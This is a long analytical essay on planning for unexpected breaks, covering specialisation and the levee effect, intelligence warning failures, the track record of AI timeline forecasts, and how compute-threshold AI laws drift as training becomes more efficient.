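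Near the best split, moving a little protection from one route to the other barely changes the expected loss, because the gain on one route almost cancels the loss on the other. But it makes a large difference to the neglected route, where protection is scarce. The expected loss rises as the defender moves further from the best split, and at a forecast of 0.99 it is 0.08 higher with an even split than with the best one. So a planner who gives up the last few per cent of efficiency may gain a lot of protection for a small increase in expected loss, while one who ignores the forecast altogether accepts a large increase for the remaining protection.

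### How organisations come to fit the expected case

The imaginary forester fits the design to the forecast on purpose. Companies and governments sometimes do the same, but they can also become specialised without anyone intending it.

Factories are a familiar example of deliberately fitting a system to the expected case. The American economist George Stigler pointed out in *Production and Distribution in the Short Run* (1939) that a plant built for one level of output will make that output more cheaply than a plant built to run tolerably well at many levels. Suppose, with invented figures, that a specialised plant makes 1,000 units a week for $10 each, but that its cost rises to $18 each when it makes only 500. A flexible plant makes 1,000 units for $11 each, or 500 for $14 each. The specialised plant saves $1,000 in a full week and costs $2,000 more in a slow one, so the flexible plant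 is cheaper overall only if more than one week in three is slow.

Flexibility can also mean being able to make different things. General Motors developed an assembly plant that could handle three sizes of car frame, so a fall in demand for one size need not leave the plant idle. But this flexibility raises a company's costs in ordinary times. A rival with a specialised plant can undersell it until demand changes, and the flexible company may not last long enough to benefit.

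Learning can have a similar effect. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguishes *exploitation*, the refinement of what an organisation already does (such as product development), from *exploration*, the search for something new (such as basic research). The rewards of exploitation are more certain and arrive sooner and closer to the people who did the work. Success at a familiar task makes people better at it, which makes further success more likely, so they do more of it. An organisation can become so skilled at an inferior method that it never gives a fair chance to a better one it has little experience with.

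March tested part of this argument with a simulation. The simulated world consists of 30 facts, each with two possible values. An organisation holds a set of official beliefs about these facts, and its 50 members have their own. Members gradually adopt the official beliefs, while the official beliefs move towards those of members whose beliefs are more accurate. If the facts don't change, everyone ends up with the same beliefs, which are more accurate than the ones they started with but still imperfect.

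March then gave each fact a 2 per cent chance of changing in every period. The organisation's knowledge rose at first but later fell until it was no better than guessing, because once all the members agreed, the organisation had nobody left to learn from. When March replaced about a tenth of the members with newcomers in each period, the organisation kept a moderate level of knowledge indefinitely. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they disagreed with the official view and were sometimes right.

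The complete collapse depends on the strong assumption that nobody in the simulation ever looks at the world directly. A real company that misjudges its customers will notice falling sales. The simulation is more relevant to organisations that rarely get such feedback, like an army in peacetime or an agency that prepares for rare emergencies. If they recruit people who already share the official view, March's remedy is much less effective.

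In the two-route model, the loss on a route depends only on the protection there. The loss behind a levee (an embankment that keeps a river off the surrounding land) also depends on how many people have moved in because they think the land is safe. White (1945), in *Human Adjustment to Floods*, wrote that "flood losses are largely acts of man". The American government was then paying at least half the cost of flood protection, and White argued that this subsidy drew people onto plains that might otherwise have stayed almost empty. He added that if a flood goes over the top of a levee, the people behind it suffer the maximum loss, whereas a reservoir or a deepened channel still reduces the damage from a flood too big for it.

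This is now known as the *levee effect*. *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* treats it as the most studied form of a wider problem, in which policies meant to reduce flood damage encourage building in places that can flood by giving people a false sense of security. American rules can make it worse. Larry Buss, an official of the US Army Corps of Engineers, explains in *Unnatural Disaster* that once a levee meets the requirements of the National Flood Insurance Program, nobody manages the land behind it as a floodplain. Developers can then build there as if the river could not reach it.

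The Jamuna River in Bangladesh allows an unusual comparison because it has had a levee on only one bank since the 1960s, and the levee is reliably maintained only in certain places. *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* compares two urban and two rural areas with different levels of protection. The better-protected areas had gained more people and property over the decades. When floods came in 2017, death rates were lower in the less protected areas. This fits the theory well, but the sample is only four areas, and towns can grow for reasons unrelated to levees.

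White himself thought levees did not appear to cause major changes in how cities used their land. He suggested that reservoirs and channel works might increase average losses by attracting settlement, but said the evidence was meagre. Levees can also be worth building despite the levee effect. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* reports that levees in one district on the Mississippi system left the district better off overall, preventing $51 million of flood damage a year, although a third of the homes behind them faced a higher risk of damage than they would have without a levee.

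### Where the models stop being a good guide

Carlson and Doyle say that their forest is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system". Some evidence suggests that real systems share its statistics. Manning and colleagues report that their resource model correctly predicts how the frequency of wildfires, power cuts and large web files declines with size. But Newman and colleagues, working with a continuous version of the forest, got a much steeper decline than records of real forest fires show. These comparisons concern the sizes of losses under normal conditions, so they do not test the claim that matters here, that real systems fail badly when conditions change.

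The forest also has a single designer, while many people run an economy or a power grid. In *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011) divided a 128-by-128 grid into equal plots, each with an owner who cared only about the trees on that plot. They placed most of the lightning in one corner, let the owners adjust to it and to one another, and then moved the centre of the lightning to random places. With 16 to 1,024 owners, the forest was much less fragile than with a single designer.

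This happened because owners far from the dangerous corner built firebreaks to keep out fires from poorly protected neighbours. A single designer would have seen these as a waste of land, but they spread protection across the whole forest and were already in place when the lightning moved. With fewer than 256 owners, the total result stayed fairly close to the best possible in many of the settings tested. With thousands of owners, the advantage usually disappeared, because a plot of four cells is too small to be worth a firebreak. If planting was free and every cell had its own owner, they all planted trees and one spark burned the entire forest. Moderate duplication between independent organisations may therefore be worth more than it seems in a year when nothing goes wrong.

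Unlike a planted forest, organisations can also learn. Suppose the two-route defender faces the same problem every year and, after a reversal, needs one year to move the units. With a forecast of 0.90, the extra losses in that year cancel what the specialised split saves in a little over four normal years. With a forecast of 0.99, they cancel about eleven years of savings. If moving the units takes two years, both figures double. A close fit to the forecast is therefore reasonable for anyone who can change course quickly, provided that the first loss is not fatal, but France had no second year in which to rebalance.

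For floods, there is little evidence on whether people learn from such losses. Many scientists have studied how building affects flood risk, but *The failed-levee effect* notes that there are only a few studies of how past floods affect later building.

The loss is larger than in the models when an opponent looks for the weak point, as the German army did with the Maginot Line. An attacker who can see the 7.5 to 2.5 split and is free to choose will attack by B, and the loss will be 0.40. With the split for a forecast of 0.99, the loss will be 1.09. An even split keeps the loss at 0.20 whatever the attacker does, and no other fixed division of the ten units can guarantee a smaller loss. Real attackers usually have less freedom, and if B is a much harder road for them, the defender can still justify putting more on A.

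Even an equal split protects only the routes that the defender has thought of. If there is a third route with no units on it, the formula gives an unlimited loss there. The obvious remedy is to keep some units uncommitted. If the defender puts four units on each known route and keeps two that can move to wherever the attack comes, the loss on either route is one-sixth, or 0.17. This is nearly as low as the specialised plan's loss when its forecast is right, and it does not depend on the forecast. On the unknown third route, the two mobile units would hold the loss to 0.50. These figures assume that the mobile units arrive in time and have not already been sent elsewhere.

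## Can a technological break be seen coming?

A mobile reserve is useful only if its commander learns of the attack early enough to move it. Warning can fail in three ways. There may be no signal to observe, as when a rival government keeps a weapons programme secret. Signals may go unnoticed among other information. Or leaders may receive a clear warning and not act on it. Collecting more information helps when signals are missing, but it can make buried signals harder to find, and it doesn't help when leaders already have the warning and are waiting for proof.

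### Signals, noise and ignored warnings

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic study of buried signals. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages in 1941, and by late November the government expected war. But the evidence pointed to several possible targets, and the army commander in Hawaii guarded mainly against sabotage. On the morning of the attack, radar operators on Oahu reported a large group of aircraft. The officer on duty was expecting American bombers from California and told them not to worry. Wohlstetter concluded that the United States had plenty of relevant information but far too much irrelevant information. The important messages are easy to find in the archives now because historians know what happened next.

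The political scientist Richard Betts held leaders more responsible. In *Surprise Despite Warning* (1980), he argued that sudden attacks often succeed despite some warning because leaders doubt it, wait for confirmation or fear the consequences of a false alarm. Israel mobilised troops in May 1973 when an Egyptian attack seemed possible, but none came. In October its leaders put off full mobilisation until the morning of the real attack.

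Langan Riekhof and Lin, drawing on Betts, describe how American analysts detected a Communist build-up in South Vietnam before the Tet Offensive of 1968 but did not expect a major attack during the Tet holiday. They add two more recent cases. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, legal and cultural barriers stopped intelligence agencies and domestic police from sharing what they knew with each other. Before Covid-19, governments had received numerous warnings of a global pandemic, but decision makers were busy with current events.

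Leaders who ignore warnings can be acting reasonably, because most warnings of rare events are false. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 out of 1,000 alarming developments turn out to be real breaks, and that an analyst warns about 90 per cent of the real ones and 10 per cent of the others. That makes 18 correct warnings and 98 false ones. About five in six warnings are therefore false, and a minister who has heard several of them may stop listening.

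Yet each alarm raises the chance of a break from 2 per cent to nearly 16 per cent. In the earlier example, the sturdier plan became cheaper than the lean one at a chance of one in eight. With those costs, the minister should act on every alarm, and will appear to have been wrong five times out of six. Few politicians stay in office with that record, which may explain Betts's pattern better than stupidity does.

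### DeepSeek's R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a Chinese model that shocked Washington but not most AI researchers. American policymakers had assumed that China could not produce advanced, globally competitive AI at scale. According to the Hoover Institution, signs to the contrary had been visible for months in Chinese academic papers, patents and commercial activity.

Langan Riekhof and Lin give two reasons officials missed them. Officials did not talk often enough to researchers in universities and companies, who had a more accurate picture. China watchers also failed to imagine that Chinese engineers might take a different approach. American export controls had restricted China's access to the best chips, so the engineers wrote software that exploited the specific features of the chips they had. Programmers had known this technique for decades but had mostly dropped it while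 computing power kept getting cheaper, and outsiders had come to assume that better hardware was always the answer.

For the officials, R1 looks more like Pearl Harbor than Tet. The information existed, but nothing in Langan Riekhof and Lin's account shows that anyone gave them a specific warning that they rejected. The claim that most researchers were unsurprised is also weaker than it sounds, because the paper supports it with a discussion among Stanford academics published in February 2025, after the release, when people could easily feel they had known all along. Predictions dated before the release would be better evidence.

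A few months' notice of R1 would have helped only if officials had already prepared a response. Langan Riekhof and Lin complain that reviews of surprises usually focus on the failure to warn, which lets policymakers avoid blame for their own inaction. They want reviewers to also ask why nobody had written a contingency plan and what harm this caused.

### What AI researchers expected

AI forecasts are a harder test of foresight, because forecasters put their expectations on record before the event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares two rounds of the largest survey of AI researchers. Language models drafted most of this RAND review, and its human authors checked it. In the 2022 round, which had 738 responses, the median estimate was an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. In the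 2023 round, which had 2,778 responses, the date moved up to 2047.

The same researchers also gave dates for the full automation of labour, and the median moved from 2164 to 2116. A machine that beat people at every task could presumably do every job, yet the two answers in 2023 were 69 years apart. The estimates depend too heavily on the question's wording to be firm.

On Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from many volunteers, the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. If forecasts are sound, the direction of the next revision should be unpredictable, because a forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next year ought to choose it now. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that forecasters were too slow to learn from the evidence.

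### Forecasts that were too slow, and some that were too fast

Nobody can yet grade forecasts of AGI, but some shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a tournament the institute held in 2022 with 169 participants, including specialists and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records at predicting world events. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and both groups had expected much less progress in AI than occurred.

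| What happened | Probability given by specialists | Probability given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

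Better language models raised all the scores together, so the four results amount to one large surprise. If the events had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen.

The forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the two groups' median forecasts were 320,000 and 600,000. The participants were therefore poor at telling which technology would speed up, rather than simply pessimistic about technology.

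Over all 38 questions, individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules: assume no change, and continue the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Planners should not take too much comfort from this, because a rule that continues the trend will score well in most years but can never predict a break.

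Some forecasters have expected AI to progress faster than it did. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, described AI systems taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reviewed their own group's scenario and found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. The scenario predicted a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. The best actual score was 74.5 per cent, only slightly above the starting point of 72. A separate survey of forecasters predicted 88 per cent by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81.

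The 65 per cent figure is uncertain. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gives 75 per cent, and by July 2026 the group had also raised its preferred figure to about 75 per cent because of further data. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Still, anyone who had planned for the scenario's dates would have been early.

### A panel that expected 2050

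The Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel of more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers collected between 20 April and 11 May. The institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. AGI meant a commercially available system that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

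The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the median expert expected it in 2050 and superforecasters expected it in 2047.

Before the panel's survey had closed, a new AI model came close to the level the panel had forecast for the end of 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of software tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. In April 2026 the best model could complete tasks of 1.5 hours with 80 per cent success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. This does not prove the forecasts wrong, but it was about four-fifths of the increase the forecasters expected by the end of the year, with more than seven months left.

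### When the trend itself bends

A planner who distrusts experts can extrapolate from past data instead. Until early 2026, pretraining loss appeared to follow one of the steadiest trends in AI. A language model begins its training by learning to predict text, and its *pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

In November 2026 the AI company OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, tested on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the results, meeting in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until then, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is about seven times as fast. A forecast made in January 2026 by extending the old line would have had more than three years of steady data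 behind it and still have been wrong within weeks.

With only 13 models, each line rests on few points, and the cause of the bend is in dispute. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation than AI speeding up its own development. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and when it solved the problem, two years of ordinary human research and unused computing power took effect almost at once. gw does not insist that this is true, but argues that METR should have presented it as the default explanation.

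Two broad indexes of AI capability showed no such break at the same time. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news item, describes a METR note of 5 December on the possible reason. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which the loss figure does not measure.

The opposite happened with two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage.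 Someone watching only the loss would therefore have missed the jump to o3, and the capability indexes alone would not have revealed the bend of February 2026.

METR also spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic to look for a change in the pace of progress. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese news report on the assessment, gives the pace since October 2025 as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The company's combined test score had been rising by about 15 points a year and was now rising by about 29. METR guessed that by October 2026 perhaps 80 per cent of the extra speed came from AI helping with the research, which is what a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is about.

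These results call for caution. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the multiple ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean almost no change. METR concluded that growth in computing power could not explain the speed-up, but the published version leaves out the evidence. The 80 per cent figure is a guess that METR itself called very uncertain.

Another explanation for the acceleration does not involve AI systems doing AI research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger points out that OpenAI's models roughly doubled their rate of improvement in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's models did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration may be the result of the same change, made later.

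These explanations lead to very different dates. Suppose a milestone was ten years away on the old trend. If a company has just gained two years of progress from delayed work and then returns to its old pace, the milestone is eight years away. If the pace has doubled for good, it is five years away. If AI keeps speeding up AI research, so that the pace doubles every year from the old rate, it is about three years away. A few months of data after the trend bends fit all three explanations fairly well.

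### The revision of November 2026

The AI Futures Project largely accepted METR's estimate for Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and four colleagues (2026) mainly asked when a company would rather keep its AI and dismiss all its human researchers than keep the best human researchers and have no AI. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest of the six, had given an even chance of it happening before 2029. In November all six thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

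The size of the revision shows how badly the previous forecast had done. If 80 per cent of Anthropic's extra speed comes from AI, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, a figure that high by November had less than a 4 per cent chance. Less than three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident.

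Kokotajlo's forecasts had also shifted before that. Sarma and colleagues report that in late 2025 his expected date for AGI slipped from about 2027 to about 2030. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought his date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The two milestones differ, but within roughly a year the group had returned to the dates of its original scenario. Honest forecasters should be willing to revise their dates in either direction, but swings of several years on a few months' evidence show how little anyone could rely on the earlier dates.

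METR's estimate was the biggest single reason for the November revision, so the revision is not independent evidence of a speed-up. The authors say they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors. They also want AI development paused or slowed, though this does not make them wrong.

Definitions explain only part of the gap between them and the institute's panel. AI that can do all white-collar work is at least as demanding as the panel's definition of AGI, apart from its conditions on price and general agreement. Those conditions might explain a delay of a few years, but hardly two decades. The panel also answered six months earlier, before METR's findings at Anthropic.

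### Spending on forecasts, or relying on them less

The bend in OpenAI's loss is a good argument for investing in better forecasts. It happened in February, but outsiders didn't learn of it until November because only OpenAI had the data. This was an ordinary case of missing information, and publication fixed it. Sarma and colleagues recommend that AI companies track how much of their research AI is doing, in a form they could share, and that independent groups test the models behind influential forecasts. They also recommend monitoring much more often than an annual survey would.

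Some improvements to forecasting take little effort. In the 2022 tournament, the median of everyone's answers was far more accurate than a typical participant's answer. AI can also produce forecasts in large numbers. *AI forecasting in 2026* compares Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the probability given and what happened. A perfect score is zero, and always saying 50 per cent earns 0.25. In October 2025 the model GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4.5, so that gap may already have closed.

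Planners still have to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust, and short-term accuracy is not a reliable guide. In the tournament, the participants who did best on short-term questions did not share a particular view of long-term dangers. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasts alter what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation about the pace of improvement in computer chips became a target for the whole industry, and confident forecasts of AGI attract money that may bring it closer. An official also cannot tell from a probability alone whether a particular action would change it. Sarma and colleagues suggest asking conditional questions instead, such as how the outlook would change under a different investment policy.

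They advise using forecasts to choose which futures to prepare for, much as the British government does with its AI scenarios. They consider trends in computing power and the general movement towards earlier dates fairly robust signals, and specific dates weak ones.

A forecast's median date matters less to a planner than the chance of a break during the life of the plan. The institute's experts are known for saying 2050, but they also gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 if it comes this century at all. They put the chance of it coming this century at 80 per cent, so the overall chance by 2039 is about 20 per cent.

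A plan for a power station or a training programme for doctors might have to make sense until 2039. If the costs are like the minister's, the panel's figures favour the sturdier plan, because 20 per cent is more than one in eight. The AI Futures Project's figures also favour it, although the two groups' dates are more than twenty years apart. If the plan runs only to the end of 2027, the two sets of figures support opposite choices, so the planner has to decide on other grounds.

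## What happened to AI rules built on an expected path of growth?

Several governments have written AI laws that impose special duties on developers of any model whose *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds a fixed figure. The drafters assumed that the models trained with the most computation would continue to be the most capable, and so the most dangerous. In 2023 this was a fair description of the default trajectory. It was also a load-bearing assumption in Dewar's sense, because inspecting the models above the threshold does little good if the dangerous ones take less computation to train.

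### Why regulators chose to count operations

A regulator who waits for test results learns which models need attention only after developers have trained them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains why training compute looked like a better starting point. Developers can calculate it before training begins, and outsiders can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Training runs large enough to cross a compute threshold are expensive, so the rules mostly spare small developers. Compute had also tracked capability. Across 231 language models, those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting text.

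Training most language models takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable value inside the model) for each piece of text in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion pieces of text, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

An inspector can also estimate training compute from the hardware. Meta used 16,384 chips, each with a top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, the chips would have needed about 67 days, which is believable because large training runs usually last two to four months. Where Erben and colleagues could compare the two methods, the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which is small compared with the tenfold difference between one law's threshold and another's.

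The state laws in the table come from *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) compares AI rules up to June 2026.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Other criteria | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10²⁶ | A lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
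| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ for the strictest duties | Officials can also designate smaller models | In force since August 2024; these duties have applied since August 2025 |
| California S.B. 1047 | 10²⁶ | Training cost of at least $100 million | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California S.B. 53 | 10²⁶ | Developer's annual revenue of at least $500 million | The governor signed it in September 2025 |
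| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Developer's annual revenue of at least $500 million | The governor signed it in December 2025 |

In the EU, a developer whose model is above the threshold must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The California and New York laws are lighter and mainly require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report incidents. Llama 3.1 is above the EU threshold but not the two state ones.

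When the White House set its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations in 2023, no known model had used that much computation. The first to do so in the records of Epoch AI, a research group, was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. The White House was therefore betting that the next generation of models would be both larger and more worrying.

### How a fixed threshold drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations, for example with better data or more efficient designs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) puts this gain at about sixfold a year. According to Epoch AI, the method combines the trend in models' capabilities with data on their compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software.

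At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations when a law began takes 10²⁵ about 15 months later. If efficiency rises only threefold a year, the same fall takes about 25 months. The largest training runs have also grown, by about 4.6 times a year according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Lawmakers would have to lower the threshold to keep covering the same capability, but raise it to keep covering only the largest runs.

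| Years after the law begins | Threshold needed to cover the same capability | Threshold needed to stay equally close to the largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 9.7 × 10²⁷ |

If nobody changes the threshold for three years, a developer can then train a model just below it and have no obligations under the rule, even though training an equally capable model at the start would have taken about 200 times the threshold.

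Whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold depends on the law's purpose. They have to keep lowering it to cover every model capable of a certain harm, but keep raising it to cover only the most advanced models of the day. After two years, the two corrected thresholds differ by a factor of more than 750. Erben and colleagues say regulators need to decide which aim they have.

The EU has the lower threshold and a reason to raise it over time, because its law defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. California has a reason to lower its higher threshold, because its law defines catastrophic risk by fixed amounts of harm, such as 50 deaths.

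The danger from a given capability can also change. Erben and colleagues point out that a risky model may become less risky if other AI models help people defend themselves. California would then not need to cut its threshold by a factor of six every year, but nobody has measured how quickly such defences improve.

### Capability that the count misses

Epoch AI, writing with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, argues that periodically revising the compute threshold is unlikely to be enough because the whole training process has changed. Revisions could be enough if better pretraining algorithms were the only change. When the EU drafted its law, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, but developers now get much of a model's capability in other ways.

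In *distillation*, developers train a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance and took about 3 per cent of the compute. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models similarly, with help from a much larger one. Regulators usually count only the student's training, although much of the student's ability comes from computation used to train the teacher.

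A stronger model can also write training text for a weaker one. Generating such text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of its pretraining budget, which Epoch AI calls an extreme case. The EU law's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. Erben and colleagues would not count the generation of any data that a developer could reuse for other models, partly because an auditor can hardly tell from a dataset which model wrote it.

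They would count computation that directly updates the final model or produces training material tailored to the model's current state. The choice of rule can change the total greatly. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 540 times as much computation to generate each move as to learn from it. Their rule would count all of this computation, while one that counted only the learning would leave out more than 99 per cent of it.

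Regulators do count the operations used for reinforcement learning after pretraining, but they give them the same weight as any others, even though these operations can add far more capability. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions and 95 per cent on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 48 and 50 per cent for GPT-4o. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10 per cent extra compute, and that the same amount of further pretraining would have made almost no difference.

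Anthropic's models show the same pattern as GPT-4o and o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives them capability scores of 130, 133 and 140.

Some of o1's improvement came from computation after training. The model can work through a problem at length before it answers, and users who pay for more of this computation can often get a better result from the same model. Tools such as web search or a programming environment also help. Epoch AI cites Claude Code, which lets a Claude model write and run software and use outside tools and databases. None of this adds to training compute, so a model can become more dangerous after release without getting closer to the threshold.

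### Too many models, or too few

In April 2025 the main worry was that the rules would soon cover too many models. About 30 publicly available models exceeded the EU's 10²⁵ threshold then. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed it by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶.

Kumar and Manning first projected that the world's total AI computation would grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that developers would use 30 to 40 per cent of it to train models for release, and would divide this between large and small models much as they had from 2017 to 2023. Then they ran the projection 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The method reproduced the counts for 2020 to 2023, but this was an easy test because they had fitted it to data from the same years.

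The forecast differs from the number of models that European officials would have to supervise because, for example, it includes models released only in China and leaves out modified versions of existing models. Still, the forecast number rises by more each year, and an office that can examine 20 models properly cannot do the same for 165.

By 2026 there was more reason to worry that the thresholds would miss important models. In December, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, counting both pretraining and reinforcement learning. In IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), company co-founder Sam McCandlish says that some of these models had advanced the frontier.

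McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute. He also said that because regulation relied on the 10²⁶ threshold, it did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

The claim covers most, but not all, of Anthropic's 2026 models. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion started by backslashN (2026), Vladimir Nesov notes that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. Nesov had earlier guessed that a group of mid-sized Claude models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations each, and revised the estimate after the disclosure. Regulators need figures from the companies themselves if a careful outsider's estimate can be off by a factor of three or more.

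Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10²⁶ also looks too high so far. They expected 12 to 38 models above that level by the end of 2026, and Epoch AI's median projection in May 2025 was about 30. CSIS reports that a year later Epoch AI was tracking three: Grok 3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The true number is probably higher because most companies keep their compute secret. Those who warned that the threshold would cover too many models had also extrapolated the growth of compute. If developers can reach the frontier with less compute, fewer models will exceed the threshold and more of the dangerous ones will stay below it.

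A regulator that goes by compute alone can examine a weaker model and miss a stronger one. GPT-4.5 was one of the three models above 10²⁶ operations, but it scored 137 on the same capability index, 12 points below o3, which was not among the three.

Proposed international agreements may also be weaker if dangerous models can be trained with little compute, because inspectors would rely on finding large computing centres. backslashN fears that centres too small to monitor may already be large enough to train such models. Nesov replies that this depends on which capabilities are dangerous, since a model as strong as Fable might need about 10²⁶ operations to train even with the latest methods.

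### Repairing the rule

Defenders of compute thresholds never expected them to measure danger precisely. Kumar and Manning, following earlier work by Heim and Koessler, describe them as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination. On this view, covering a harmless model leads to one unnecessary examination. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, but the EU's AI Office can designate a model below the threshold. Californian legislators considered, then dropped, a weaker provision under which the attorney general could have reported the danger from smaller developers but would have needed a new law to act on it.

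The power to designate a model helps only if officials know about it. A developer has to report less about a model below the threshold, so officials may first learn of a dangerous model from its users.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's compute threshold to 10²⁶, so that officials could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and reviewing it twice a year. Reviewers would look at how many models the threshold covered, how much recent models had improved, and how far efficiency had risen. They also suggested tying the threshold to a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run.

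A moving threshold would keep the workload steady. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest through 2028. But a moving threshold would make the problem of efficient models worse. If one company trained a model with 2 × 10²⁷ operations, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10²⁶, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models would be exempt by a wide margin. Regulators would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer might want to keep secret.

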